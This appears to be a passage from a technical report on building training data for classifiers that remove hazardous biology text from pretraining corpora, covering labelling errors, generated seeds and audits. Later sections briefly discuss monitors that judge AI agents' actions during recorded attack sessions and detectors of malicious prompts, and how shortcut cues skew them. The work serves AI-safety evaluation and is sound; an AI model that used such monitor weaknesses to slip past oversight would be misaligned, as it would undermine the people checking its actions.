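The number of combinations grows so fast that Calabrese and colleagues had to limit the groups and expressions they used, and they deliberately included implausible posts. The problem would be more serious for a hazard classifier, because a full quota would require hazardous documents on every subject, and somebody would have to write them where none exist.

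Looser quotas only limit how much any subject can contribute. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) built a set of hateful posts for each targeted group, with equal numbers from four existing datasets. When a dataset had too few posts about a group, the researchers repeated some of them, up to twice over, and they left out groups with too few examples to train on. Someone who capped COVID papers in a biology seed set would likewise have to repeat papers on scarcer subjects or discard COVID papers, some of which may be among the few hazardous documents available.

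Adding matching negatives usually takes less work. Wiegand and colleagues recommend drawing random posts that contain the suspicious words, because random tweets about football are rarely sexist. Similarly, random web pages that mention COVID-19 are nearly all harmless, and a few thousand of them would teach a classifier that pages about oil prices or cancelled tournaments are harmless. They would teach it little about technical papers on the virus, which someone would have to check one by one. They also wouldn't help much at a threshold as low as the one O'Brien and colleagues use. If the seed set held 3,000 positives about COVID-19 and the classifier judged by subject alone, it would need more than 282,000 harmless COVID pages in training to keep such pages, which is more than the whole training set contains.

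To reweight the existing seeds, the builder multiplies the training penalty for each negative by *p*₊(*t*) ÷ *p*₋(*t*), which gives each subject the same share of the total weight among negatives as among positives. Suppose again that a virus accounts for 30% of the positives and 1% of 130,000 negatives. Each of the 1,300 negatives about the virus then counts 30 times, as does any wrong label among them, and each of the other negatives counts about 0.7 times. This uneven weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 13,700, so the 130,000 negatives provide roughly as much information as a tenth as many equally weighted ones.

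Full matching also discards the evidence that a document's subject provides. Applied strictly, it gives zero weight to every negative on a subject that has no positives, so the classifier would never learn that football is harmless. A better goal is for each subject to have the same share of hazardous documents in training as it has among the texts the classifier will judge. O'Brien and colleagues' web pages come close to this if Llama's labels are about right. Checking a subject's share by hand is slow. If 1% of the flagged pages on a subject were hazardous, a sample of 500 would contain about five, too few to tell a share of 1% from one of 2%.

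## Seeds labelled or written by language models

Language models wrote or labelled most of the running case's seeds. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 training documents, of which 37% are original texts that carry the label of the collection they came from. A Llama model wrote another 32% by rewriting such texts, and the remaining 30% are real web pages that Llama labelled.

When a language model labels real documents from the target corpus, the seeds look like the text the classifier will judge, which removes much of the distribution shift in style and subject. But the classifier also learns the model's mistakes, and it learns only from the documents the builder chose to have labelled. When a model writes the seeds instead, the builder can get examples of anything, including kinds of hazardous text that are too rare to find, and as many negatives as positives. But the generated documents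 read differently from real web pages, and real hazardous pages may contain things the model would never write.

### Labelling flagged web pages

Llama 3.3 70B judged about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged, but it would have been far too slow to use as the filter itself. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that judging these pages took 4.45 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and the main corpus contains about 460 times as many flagged documents. With the same computation per page, Llama would have needed about 2 × 10²² operations to judge them all, or 65% of the computation used to train the language model. ModernBERT did the job with about one three-hundredth as many operations.

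Drawing seeds only from flagged pages suits a classifier that judges only flagged documents, but it excluded 91.58% of the main corpus as a source of seeds. A web page that describes something dangerous without using at least two of the 6,178 terms never reaches Llama, so labelling more flagged pages cannot reveal that the keyword list missed it.

The keyword list's published recall doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages the list missed, because the test set includes only hazardous pages that the list flagged. Adding these pages raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, but the rise isn't evidence that the list works as well on the web as on papers. The list had caught about 9,588 of the 9,782 positives in the test documents without web pages, and the 1,027 added pages brought this to about 10,615 of 10,809.

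Labelling a random sample of unflagged pages would hardly help. If 1 in 100,000 of them were hazardous, the main corpus would contain about 3,750 such pages, but a sample of 75,000 would probably include at most one. A builder could do better by labelling pages that contain exactly one term from the list, or pages found by a different kind of search. These samples wouldn't be representative, but they could show what sort of page the list misses.

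The labelled pages also all came from one of the filter's sources, the web corpus DCLM, while the mixture for the last phase of training also included academic papers, Wikipedia, StackExchange and the instructions in Flan. The classifier seems to have made many mistakes on StackExchange, for example, which it could have learned to avoid from labelled StackExchange questions. Having Llama judge 2,000 flagged documents from each of five more sources would have added about 13% to the labelling.

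### The labelling instructions as a definition

The classifier isn't trained on Llama's instructions, but it learns them indirectly through Llama's labels. Its ideal score for a kind of web page is the share of such pages that Llama labelled hazardous, even if a biologist would have labelled them differently.

O'Brien and colleagues published their instructions to Llama but withheld the list of hazardous categories. They told Llama to lean towards labelling borderline and COVID text as hazardous, to count a document as hazardous if it matched at least one category, and to answer without explanation.

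With an "any single entry" rule, small error rates on each entry add up. Suppose the list has 20 entries, and Llama wrongly matches each to 0.25% of harmless pages, independently of the others. It would then label 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%, of harmless pages hazardous. Llama labelled 11.4% of the flagged pages hazardous. If it caught every hazardous page and made this 5% error on the rest, only 6.7% of the flagged pages were hazardous, and about two fifths of the pages it labelled hazardous were harmless.

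The team does not report how often Llama agreed with a human reader, so nobody else can tell how accurate Llama's labels are. They tuned the wording of the instructions until Llama performed well on their validation documents. Before Llama's own labels existed, these documents were papers, rewritten papers and texts on other subjects, with labels from Li and colleagues' corpora. The chosen instructions were therefore the ones that best reproduced the difference between the forget and retain papers. Llama then applied them to oil-price reports and tournament pages, on which nobody had tested them.

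So the proxy label from the exam's source papers was passed to the web pages through a prompt. This matters most for the negatives, because Llama's web pages make up 41% of the training negatives but less than 10% of the positives. They are also the main source from which the classifier can learn what harmless web writing about disease looks like.

### Labelling medicine, word by word

Rathi and Radford also had models label real documents, but they did not need a keyword list to find them, because the knowledge they wanted to remove as a stand-in for hazard was medical, and medicine is common. Their finished document classifier marked 18% of their web corpus as medical, so the roughly 32,000 web documents in their seed set probably included several thousand medical ones. For a topic found in only 1 in 1,000 web documents, those 32,000 would have included about 32 examples. Their method avoids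 the selection effect but would be hard to copy for a rare hazard.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 labelled all 128,000 seed documents for the document classifier. The token classifier needed a label for every token, which no collection has, so Rathi and Radford got these labels from the inner workings of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B.

Partway through its computation, Gemma represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts each list into a longer one, here with about 16,000 entries called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Many latents respond to something a person could name, such as references to health or names of pharmaceutical drugs.

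Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short explanation of what each latent responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the explanation to classify the latent as medical or not. The researchers discarded latents whose explanations matched poorly, which left 600. They then labelled a token medical if at least two of the 600 responded to it at least four standard deviations more strongly than usual. They required two because some latents are so general that they respond to a lot of ordinary biochemistry.

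This rule picks out isolated words, so they also labelled a token medical if it was next to a medical token and at least one of the 600 latents was active on it, however weakly. They repeated this until no labels changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", the label can spread from "catheter" to the other two words. Finally, they transferred the labels to the slightly different tokens that their models use, and trained a linear probe on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

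They used the autoencoder only to make seeds, because running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute. They chose the settings, such as the four standard deviations, mostly by looking at the results.

Models also labelled the test sets on which the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.856 to 0.941, so the scores measure how well a classifier reproduces its labeller. Rathi and Radford describe their token labels as systematically noisy, and they hope a classifier will learn the right distinction from them instead of copying them perfectly. But such a classifier would lose points on this test whenever it correctly disagreed with its labeller.

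Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three medical exams that they planned to use for testing. It includes virology, immunology and neurological disorders, but excludes epidemiology, public health, psychiatry and childcare. An article on how measles attacks the immune system would presumably count as medical, but one on how it spreads through a town would not. This definition is reasonable for a filter meant to lower scores on those exams, but the F1 score doesn't measure whether it suits any other purpose.

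The exams provide some evidence independent of the labels. Models trained on the filtered text scored at about chance on two of the exams and kept nearly all their ability in other subjects. The labels must therefore have captured much of what the exams test, even though no human had marked any tokens.

The two kinds of label also differ on how much text is medical. The autoencoder method labelled as medical only about half the tokens in the documents that the document classifier had marked, but it found at least one medical token in 77% of all documents. A single label for a document that contains both medical and non-medical tokens is wrong for some of them. Llama's labels for the web pages had the same limitation, since each was a single 0 or 1.

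The autoencoder method has a further weakness for a hazard classifier, because the latents that Rathi and Radford describe correspond to subjects, from health in general down to research on a single drug. There is surely a latent for viruses, but there may be none for instructions that would help someone spread one. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that small models may not have varied enough latents for harder subjects. Labels built from subject latents would give the classifier a strong topic cue from the start.

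### Writing both classes from rules

Developers who cannot find enough hazardous documents can have a language model write them. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in January 2025, which screen conversations with its language models. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed, and a language model used it to generate examples of allowed and disallowed content. They also added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. A more efficient successor from 2026 and Astroware's HaloGuard also work from written rules.

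Generating both classes from the same rules has a clear advantage over using rewritten papers, as in the running case. If one model writes equal numbers of positives and negatives in the same way, its habits are equally common in both classes and cancel in the formula for the ideal score, so a phrase it overuses cannot predict the label.

Even when a seed set has equal numbers of generated positives and negatives, adding ordinary human-written text makes style predictive of the label. Suppose a seed set has 50,000 generated positives, 50,000 generated negatives and 50,000 harmless pages written by people. A classifier that judged by style alone would give generated text a score of 0.5 and human writing a score of 0. The seeds contain no hazardous text in a human style, so the classifier has to extrapolate to such text, and the style lowers its score while the content raises it.

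Nearly all the older text in a pretraining corpus was written by people, so a classifier that had learned to associate human writing with harmlessness would be more likely to miss the hazardous documents there. The size of this effect is unknown, and a large classifier may give much more weight to content. The remedy is to include some real hazardous documents among the seeds, as the running case does with the 6,485 web pages that Llama labelled positive.

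### Boundary cases and debate

Generated examples tend to be repetitive and too easy, and some have the wrong label. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method that aims to solve all three problems without human labelling. It trains classifiers to check whether a chatbot's output breaks a company's own policy, starting from a description of the policy and a few unlabelled examples.

A language model (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) first lists the dimensions along which cases could differ. For a policy against giving health advice, one dimension might be how the chatbot describes an illness. The model then lists many possible values for each dimension, with a probability for each. This produces less typical values than asking for a single example would. The program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and the model writes a difficult case to match, along with an argument for the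 label.

The case then goes to a debate, where an advocate always defends the intended label and two judges independently decide whether the policy applies. One judge is instructed to interpret the policy broadly and the other strictly. If the judges disagree with the label or each other, they see the other arguments and vote again. The case enters the training set only if both judges end up agreeing with the intended label. Otherwise the model rewrites it in response to the objections and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

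One of their examples shows why a check is needed. The policy forbade a company's chatbot from disclosing the location of individual employees. When prompted for a case that complied, GPT-5-mini wrote one in which the chatbot gives a customer the names and exact coordinates of three technicians. Both judges rejected it. In the rewritten version, the chatbot refuses and offers the coordinates of service centres instead.

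Mazza and Levi tested the debate's contribution by training classifiers on 1,000 generated examples per task. Accuracy on examples from human annotators was 0.85 with the debate and 0.58 without any check, which is not far above guessing. It was 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. These results are strong evidence that a generated document's label can be wrong even when the generator was told what to write.

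The debate can also let wrong labels through or remove useful cases. The advocate never changes its position, so when it argues persuasively for a wrong label, only the other judge might argue against it. When a case is close to the boundary, the judges may disagree, and the rewriting then moves it away from the boundary. In another example, a chatbot explained the kinds of conjunctivitis, an eye infection, and listed their symptoms. One judge argued that this could influence a patient's decisions, so GPT-5-mini removed the symptoms, leaving a list of definitions that hardly anyone would mistake for health advice.

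A biology filter would have the same problem with the invented vaccine paper from earlier, which experts might disagree about because of its methods. A debate would probably remove those methods, so the classifier would get no example of the case that most needed deciding.

The table compares GPT-5-mini, which wrote and judged the examples, with the larger GPT-4.1 and with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model fine-tuned on those examples. Each cell gives accuracy first on the human test set, then on a test set that a model wrote and a person checked.

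| Task | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to repeated messages | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Protecting employees' locations | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| Checking an AI agent's plan | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.98 |
| Detecting health advice | 0.73 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5-mini on every human test, and did much better on health advice, so it did not simply learn to copy its teacher's judgements. This may be because writing a text that fits a label is easier than labelling a text that someone else wrote. However, Mazza and Levi tested their own method, and each human test set has only 112 to 200 examples, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. They also say their fine-tuned models consistently beat the alternatives, but the smallest in the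 main comparison, with 3 billion parameters, scored below GPT-5-mini on three of the four human tests.

Both prompted models also scored higher on generated tests than on human ones for locations and health advice, so these generated tests are probably just easier. But on plans, GPT-4.1 fell from 0.80 on the human test to 0.58 on the generated one, while the fine-tuned model rose from 0.93 to 0.98. The fine-tuned model may have learned the generator's particular way of writing bad plans, but the two test sets also contain different kinds of fault, which could explain the result.

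### Synthetic textbooks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, compared generated text with the corpora that Li and colleagues collected. They used the text to make models unlearn a subject and did not train a classifier, so their results are only indirect evidence about seeds.

Their method needs only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divides the subject into 10 areas and writes 20 points about each area for each of four audiences (elementary-school pupils, high-school pupils, undergraduates and PhD students), making 800 points in total. It then writes five textbook chapters on each point, and the researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

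They compared this forget set with Li and colleagues' corpus and two other sets. One contained real passages that GPT-4o-mini had selected as relevant from two large text collections. For the other, the "keyword" set, they prompted GPT-4o-mini with the name of a subject and had it list key facts. For cybersecurity, they also tried CTFTime, an existing scraped collection.

They tested each set on two models with three unlearning methods, and scored the results as

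*U* = −0.5 *S*<sub>f</sub> + 0.5 *S*<sub>r</sub>

where *S*<sub>f</sub> is the percentage change in accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge exam and *S*<sub>r</sub> is the average percentage change on three general tests. A model that lost half its exam accuracy and nothing else would score 25. The table averages the six combinations:

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' corpus | 22.4 | 15.0 |
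| Synthetic textbooks | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Real passages picked by GPT-4o-mini | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Facts listed by GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| CTFTime | not applicable | 4.3 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the textbooks are comparable to expert-curated data. In biosecurity, Li and colleagues' papers did better than the textbooks in five of the six combinations. In cybersecurity, the textbooks' higher average comes from one combination, in which they scored 20.3 and the corpus 2.0. In the other five, the textbooks averaged 16.8 and the corpus 17.6. The textbooks are still clearly better than the cheaper alternatives, and they took almost no human work.

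GPT-4o-mini wrote the textbooks and picked the passages, so comparing the two comes closest to testing written seeds against labelled ones. In biosecurity, scores on the general tests fell by about 17% on average with the passages and 9% with the textbooks. This is probably because real passages contain much besides the target subject, which the model also unlearned, while textbook sentences on biosecurity contain little else.

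Such concentrated text is useful for unlearning but much less useful for training a classifier. A filter has to judge real documents, which contain digressions, menus and several subjects, and a classifier trained only on concentrated sentences may not recognise the same knowledge when it is mixed with other material. Zhu and colleagues also tried to make models forget the Harry Potter novels, and textbooks about the novels worked better than excerpts from them, with an average score of 28.1 against 15.9. A multiple-choice test on the plot probably has more in common with a textbook about the novels than with a chapter from one, which may explain the difference. But a classifier trained on those textbooks might well fail to recognise a page of the novels.

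The audience levels would also cause trouble, because a quarter of the points were for elementary-school pupils. If a builder used the textbooks as positives, the classifier would learn to label text such as hand-washing advice for children as hazardous biology, unless the preference for long sentences happened to remove it.

### Whether generated seeds are cleaner

Supporters of generated seeds can point to balanced classes, planned coverage of subjects and examples that stick to the point. Two results also support them. The debate method's classifiers did well on human examples. When Zhu and colleagues asked two large language models which of two samples was more relevant to the subject, the models chose the generated textbooks over most of the alternatives, including Li and colleagues' biology papers.

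The preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model may rate a textbook paragraph as more relevant when it resembles what the model would write on the subject. A dense paper on one protein of one virus could matter far more to someone planning harm, yet look less relevant in its first 200 words, which were all the models were given. If a builder used similar models to write and check the seeds, both could have learned the same notion of hazard, so their agreement would prove little.

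Planning for variety helped less consistently than expected. When Zhu and colleagues removed the audiences, the points and the list of areas from their pipeline, the text became more repetitive and the average biosecurity score fell from 17.8 to 14.2, but the cybersecurity score hardly changed, from 17.3 to 16.9. The choice of generator also mattered. In tests with one of the unlearning methods, textbooks written by Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model worked about as well as GPT-4o-mini's, or better, but Llama 3 unlearned biosecurity less well from its own textbooks.

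Language models may also fail to write realistic positives. Mazza and Levi tested policies on repeated messages and health advice, which GPT-5-mini could violate freely. But a commercial model asked for a working protocol to make a pathogen should refuse or leave out the details. The positives would then be vague texts about danger, and the classifier would learn to flag that kind of vagueness. Real hazardous documents might be nothing like these texts, since a methods section contains no statement that it is dangerous.

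The debate method itself offers a practical answer to part of the objection about style. Mazza and Levi give the generator a real example each time and tell it to match the example's subject and style. A builder could do the same with flagged web pages, having a model write a positive and a negative version of each that keep the page's layout and tone. The negatives would be easy to make, but the positives would have to contain hazardous detail that the original page lacked. The builder would then have a large, well-sorted collection of dangerous text, which Li and colleagues chose not to create.

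## Finding out what a classifier has learned from its seeds

Builders usually set aside some of the seed documents before training and test the classifier on them. As in the nut recipe example, this test cannot reveal a spurious cue, because the cue also predicts the label in the test documents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line with a submission date appears in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. A classifier that looks only for this line has 95% recall on the test documents and a 5% false-positive rate. A classifier that recognises hazard could have the same scores, and a bigger test set would only measure those scores more precisely. If the line appears in 5% of both the hazardous and the harmless documents in the target corpus, the first classifier catches only 5% of the hazardous ones, no better than removing 5% of the corpus at random.

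Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that all the true articles in a popular collection of true and fake news came from one news agency, and the fake ones from other outlets. A fine-tuned network had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles but 0.689 on articles from subject categories absent from its training data, even after a correction for the different proportion of fake articles.

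### Anthropic's comparison of filters

A separate test set can mislead too, as the experiment at Anthropic showed. Chen and colleagues made their test documents by having models answer exam questions. For the harmful documents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, the exam that Li and colleagues wrote. For the harmless ones, the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam.

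On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules narrowly beat the small fine-tuned classifier, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. The team therefore compared the small classifier alone with the two-step filter, in which the large model checked the small classifier's decisions.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop. The two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score.

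Chen and colleagues point to the difference between real and synthetic documents, and also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The test documents were unlike a web corpus, since all of them were a language model's answers to exam questions. The label also matched the exam and the version of Claude that wrote the answer, so a classifier could have scored well by recognising either.

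Another possible explanation is that the two-step filter removed less text at any given threshold, because its second step presumably reviewed only documents that the small classifier had flagged. To use invented figures, if the small classifier caught 80% of the documents that teach the exam's answers and the large one agreed about 80% of those, the filter would have removed 64% of all such documents. The team does not report how much text each filter removed.

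Removing too much text may also lower the exam score, because ordinary virology papers contain much of what the WMDP questions ask about. A classifier that removed only harmful text would keep those papers, and the language model would learn the answers from them. The prompted classifier could therefore have been better at recognising hazardous text but worse at lowering the score. The slight rise may be chance, since each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, about 5% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

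An expert could help decide between these explanations by reading a few hundred documents that the small classifier flagged and the large one cleared. If many are hazardous, the large classifier is making mistakes on real text that did not show up in the synthetic test. If nearly all are harmless, the exam score probably also depends on removing harmless text. The team did read some flagged documents, which matched the content it wanted to remove, but this check could not show what either classifier had missed.

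### The keyword list's precision and recall

A test set's composition can affect a filter's score more than the filter's quality does. Adding the flagged web pages to the test set lowered the keyword list's precision from 58% to 44%, while recall stayed at 98%. O'Brien and colleagues' published counts imply that the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the smaller test set and 69% in the larger one. It flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the main corpus, so its false-positive rate on the test documents is almost useless for estimating its rate on the web.

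The 98% recall is no more informative, because the positives are all flagged web pages, papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, or rewritten versions of those papers. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the real corpus, but infer from the filtered models' low exam scores that it is high enough.

### Predicting the label from source features alone

A quick way to look for cues is to train a second classifier without any hazardous content, using only features such as each document's source, length, layout and punctuation. The builder then tests it on held-out seeds. If it does much better than a classifier that always picks the more common label, the seeds contain a cue that the real classifier could use.

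O'Brien and colleagues' published counts allow a crude version of this test. Of the 12,739 test documents that a model rewrote, 7,338 are positives, so a rule that flags every rewritten document and nothing else has 58% precision. Its recall is 68% and its F1 is 0.62, slightly above the keyword list's 0.61. It labels 71% of the test documents correctly, compared with 55% for the list. The rule does surprisingly well given that it uses no information about biology, though the comparison is unfair to the list, which the team designed to miss as little as possible.

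Verma trained a classifier on only the subject category of each article in the news collection, and it had an F1 of 1.000 because the true and fake articles had no categories in common. The agency's name also distinguished the two groups, appearing in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

When Verma removed obvious giveaways (the category field, the agency's name and duplicate articles), a simple word-based classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the highest weights still left an F1 of 0.926. House style is spread over too many words to remove by hand.

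A successful baseline shows that a cue is available, but the real classifier may not use it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined recorded sessions in which AI agents worked on live computer systems, some honestly and some carrying out an attack. They ranked the sessions by the average length of the agent's commands, treating shorter commands as more suspicious. This ranking had an AUC of 0.910, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 91% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen honest session. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. But when they compared sessions with commands of similar length, a monitor based on a language model still had an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so the monitor must have been using something besides length.

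### Holding out one source

A builder whose seeds come from several sources can train the classifier without one source, test it on that source, and repeat this for each of the others. A cue that works only within particular sources should then fail. Leaving out a source also reduces the number of seeds, so for comparison the builder should train a classifier with the same number of seeds removed at random. If accuracy drops much more when a whole source is missing, the classifier was probably relying on something specific to that source.

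In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. A linear probe on the language model Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a collection absent from training. With three other language models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points.

A classifier trained to name the collection a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these was enough to determine a prompt's label.

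Fomin also used the held-out collections to find individual cues. The probe in this analysis gives a weight to each latent of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Rathi and Radford used to label tokens. If a latent *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>* in the full classifier and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> when collection *i* is missing, its retention is

*r<sub>j</sub>* = min over *i* of *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> ÷ *w<sub>j</sub>*

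A latent with *r<sub>j</sub>* near 1 keeps its weight whichever collection is missing, while one with *r<sub>j</sub>* near 0 or negative depends on one particular collection for its usefulness. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5, and collections with only one label accounted for most of them.

However, deleting these latents lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other latents made up for them. Fomin does not claim that these latents caused the gap. Five collections that contained both kinds of prompt also had a gap of 12.5 points. Seven standard techniques for reducing this kind of gap, including reweighting the examples, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

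A lower score on a held-out source does not prove that the classifier used a cue. The proportion of positives may have changed, which can sharply lower F1 at a fixed threshold even if the classifier still ranks documents well. When Verma tested a word-based classifier on unfamiliar news categories, its F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Correcting for the proportion of fake articles raised F1 to 0.9427, so most of the drop came from the proportions and the threshold. Average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, still fell by 5.2 points.

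The labels may also mean different things in different sources. O'Brien and colleagues could train a classifier without the web pages and test it on them, but Llama labelled those pages, while each paper takes its label from the collection it came from. A low score might reflect a difference between the two labelling methods in what counts as hazardous. And if all the sources share a cue, holding one out will not reveal that the classifier relies on it. A classifier trained without the rewritten lectures, for example, would still learn from the rewritten exams and articles, which have many of the same habits of phrasing.

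### Crossing topic with style

A builder can separate the effects of topic and style by collecting harmless documents in every combination of the two. A classifier that relies only on topic will flag lectures and web articles on the same topic equally often, while one that relies only on style will flag lectures equally often regardless of topic.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how many of 400 harmless documents in each group a biology classifier flagged:

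| | Lecture transcripts | Web articles |
|---|---|---|
| History of vaccination | 240 (60%) | 60 (15%) |
| Roman history | 40 (10%) | 4 (1%) |

The classifier flags lectures more often than web articles on both topics. On vaccination, the odds of a lecture being flagged are 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), compared with 0.18 for a web article, so the lecture style multiplies the odds by 8.5. On Roman history, it multiplies them by 11. Changing the topic from Roman history to vaccination multiplies the odds by 13.5 for lectures and about 17 for articles. This imaginary classifier therefore uses both style and topic.

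The effect of the lecture style is easier to compare across topics in odds than in percentage points. The style adds 45 percentage points on vaccination and only 9 on Roman history, but a cue that is independent of the other evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. The earlier factor of about 20 for rewritten lectures over web pages in the running case was estimated this way.

The builder should run these documents directly through the classifier, because the keyword list would clear most lectures on Roman history before they reached it. The lectures should include some that people gave and some that a model wrote. If the classifier flags only the model's lectures, it learned the style of the model that rewrote the seeds, not the form of a lecture.

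### Editing one document at a time

Documents in different groups always differ in more ways than the builder intended. Comparing a document with an edited copy avoids much of this problem, because nearly everything else stays the same. Deleting the hazardous details from a paper should change its label. If its score hardly falls, the classifier was probably responding to something else in the paper. Removing a journal's name should not change the label, so if the score changes a lot, the classifier is using the name as a cue.

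In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect malicious requests. GPT-4o rewrote each malicious request as a harmless one with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers had recognised at least 98.6% of the original requests as malicious, and they still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions.

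Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rephrase the harmless versions of two collections so that they no longer followed the pattern of a malicious request. The classifiers flagged at most 17% of the rephrased versions, so the form of the request had caused most of the false alarms. They did not test malicious requests in an ordinary form, which would have shown whether the classifiers miss harm that is phrased differently. They also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases usually had over 95% accuracy on held-out requests, which suggests that the original test was easy.

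Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested classifiers that judge a language model's answers, using edits that don't change the correct label. In one public training set, all 10,651 answers that refused a harmful request were labeled harmless, so the language of refusal predicted the label perfectly. When the team added a refusal-like sentence to harmful answers, the classifier trained on that set changed its verdict on more than a third of them. Adding unrelated sentences had almost no effect.

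Two classifiers trained on data with a wider variety of safe answers were much less sensitive to the added sentences. They differ from the first in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The builders could have spotted the risk before training by counting how often a feature appears under each label, which takes a few minutes.

Unrelated sentences served as a control, because any change to a text can shift its score slightly. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call such a control a placebo, and theirs changed only the spacing around the text. They tested language models that approve or block an AI agent's next action. In the recorded data, a tag marks text from an untrusted source. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked safe actions with the tag 74 percentage points more often than those without it.

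They then took 64 actions, half of them safe, and replaced the tag with another that also marked the text as untrusted. Haiku's block rate fell by 8.3 points overall. It still blocked all the unsafe actions, so its block rate on the safe ones fell by about 17 points. That is a real effect but much smaller than 74, probably because the tag tends to accompany suspicious text that gives Haiku a legitimate reason to be cautious. The same edit had no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, so a result for one classifier is weak evidence about another.

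For a biology filter, deletions are the safest edits, because adding hazardous details to a harmless page would mean writing them. Whoever makes the edits also has to check that each edited page's label is correct. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have people confirm that their edits preserved the meaning, and they note that the new tag made the untrusted source more explicit.

### Labelling documents from the target corpus

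The tests so far don't measure how well the filter works on the text it was built for. That requires labelled documents from the target corpus, but a plain random sample would contain hardly any hazardous ones. The builder can instead divide the corpus by score, label a random sample from each part, and weight each result by the size of its part.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a partial audit of this kind. The researchers ran a classifier of general harmfulness over a pretraining corpus and had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated "severe", the highest of its six levels, Claude agreed with the rating for about 2.7% and judged 61% benign. The classifier typically made mistakes on website registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets, which are full of warnings about dangerous chemicals.

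The classifier had rated 1.0% of the corpus severe, so the confirmed documents amount to about 0.027% of it. Another 3.7% of the corpus was in the next two levels. Claude judged 3 of 1,000 documents sampled from those levels severe, which extrapolates to about 0.011% of the corpus. A filter that removed only the top level would miss nearly 30% of the estimated severe documents in these three levels, though that figure depends on only three documents. The researchers did not sample the remaining 95% of the corpus, and they say their audit does not measure what the classifier missed there.

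The running case shows how much the unsampled part could matter. In the table, the sizes come from O'Brien and colleagues' figures for the scientific mixture, and the numbers of hazardous documents are invented. An expert reads 500 documents from each part:

| Part of the mixture | Documents | Hazardous in 500 (invented) | Estimated hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, score above 0.5 | 1.8 million | 50 | 180,000 |
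| Removed, score from 0.0105 to 0.5 | 2.6 million | 5 | 26,000 |
| Scored below 0.0105 and kept | 3.9 million | 1 | 8,000 |
| Cleared by the keyword list | 80.7 million | 0 | 0 to 480,000 |

The filter's precision would be about 4.7%, since 206,000 of the 4.4 million removed documents would be hazardous. Its recall is much less certain. Even after finding nothing hazardous in 500 documents, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 500, at the usual 95% confidence. In a part this large, that could be 480,000 documents, so recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. To show that the keyword list missed no more than 20,000 hazardous documents, the expert would have to read about 12,000 of the documents it cleared and find nothing hazardous.

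Samples near the threshold can also reveal cues. Documents with the same score should be hazardous equally often, whatever their style. Suppose the expert reads 2,000 web pages and 2,000 lectures that all scored close to 0.0105, and finds 20 hazardous web pages but only 4 hazardous lectures (again invented). This suggests that the lectures reached that score with less evidence of hazard because their style raised it. With smaller samples, the difference could easily be due to chance.

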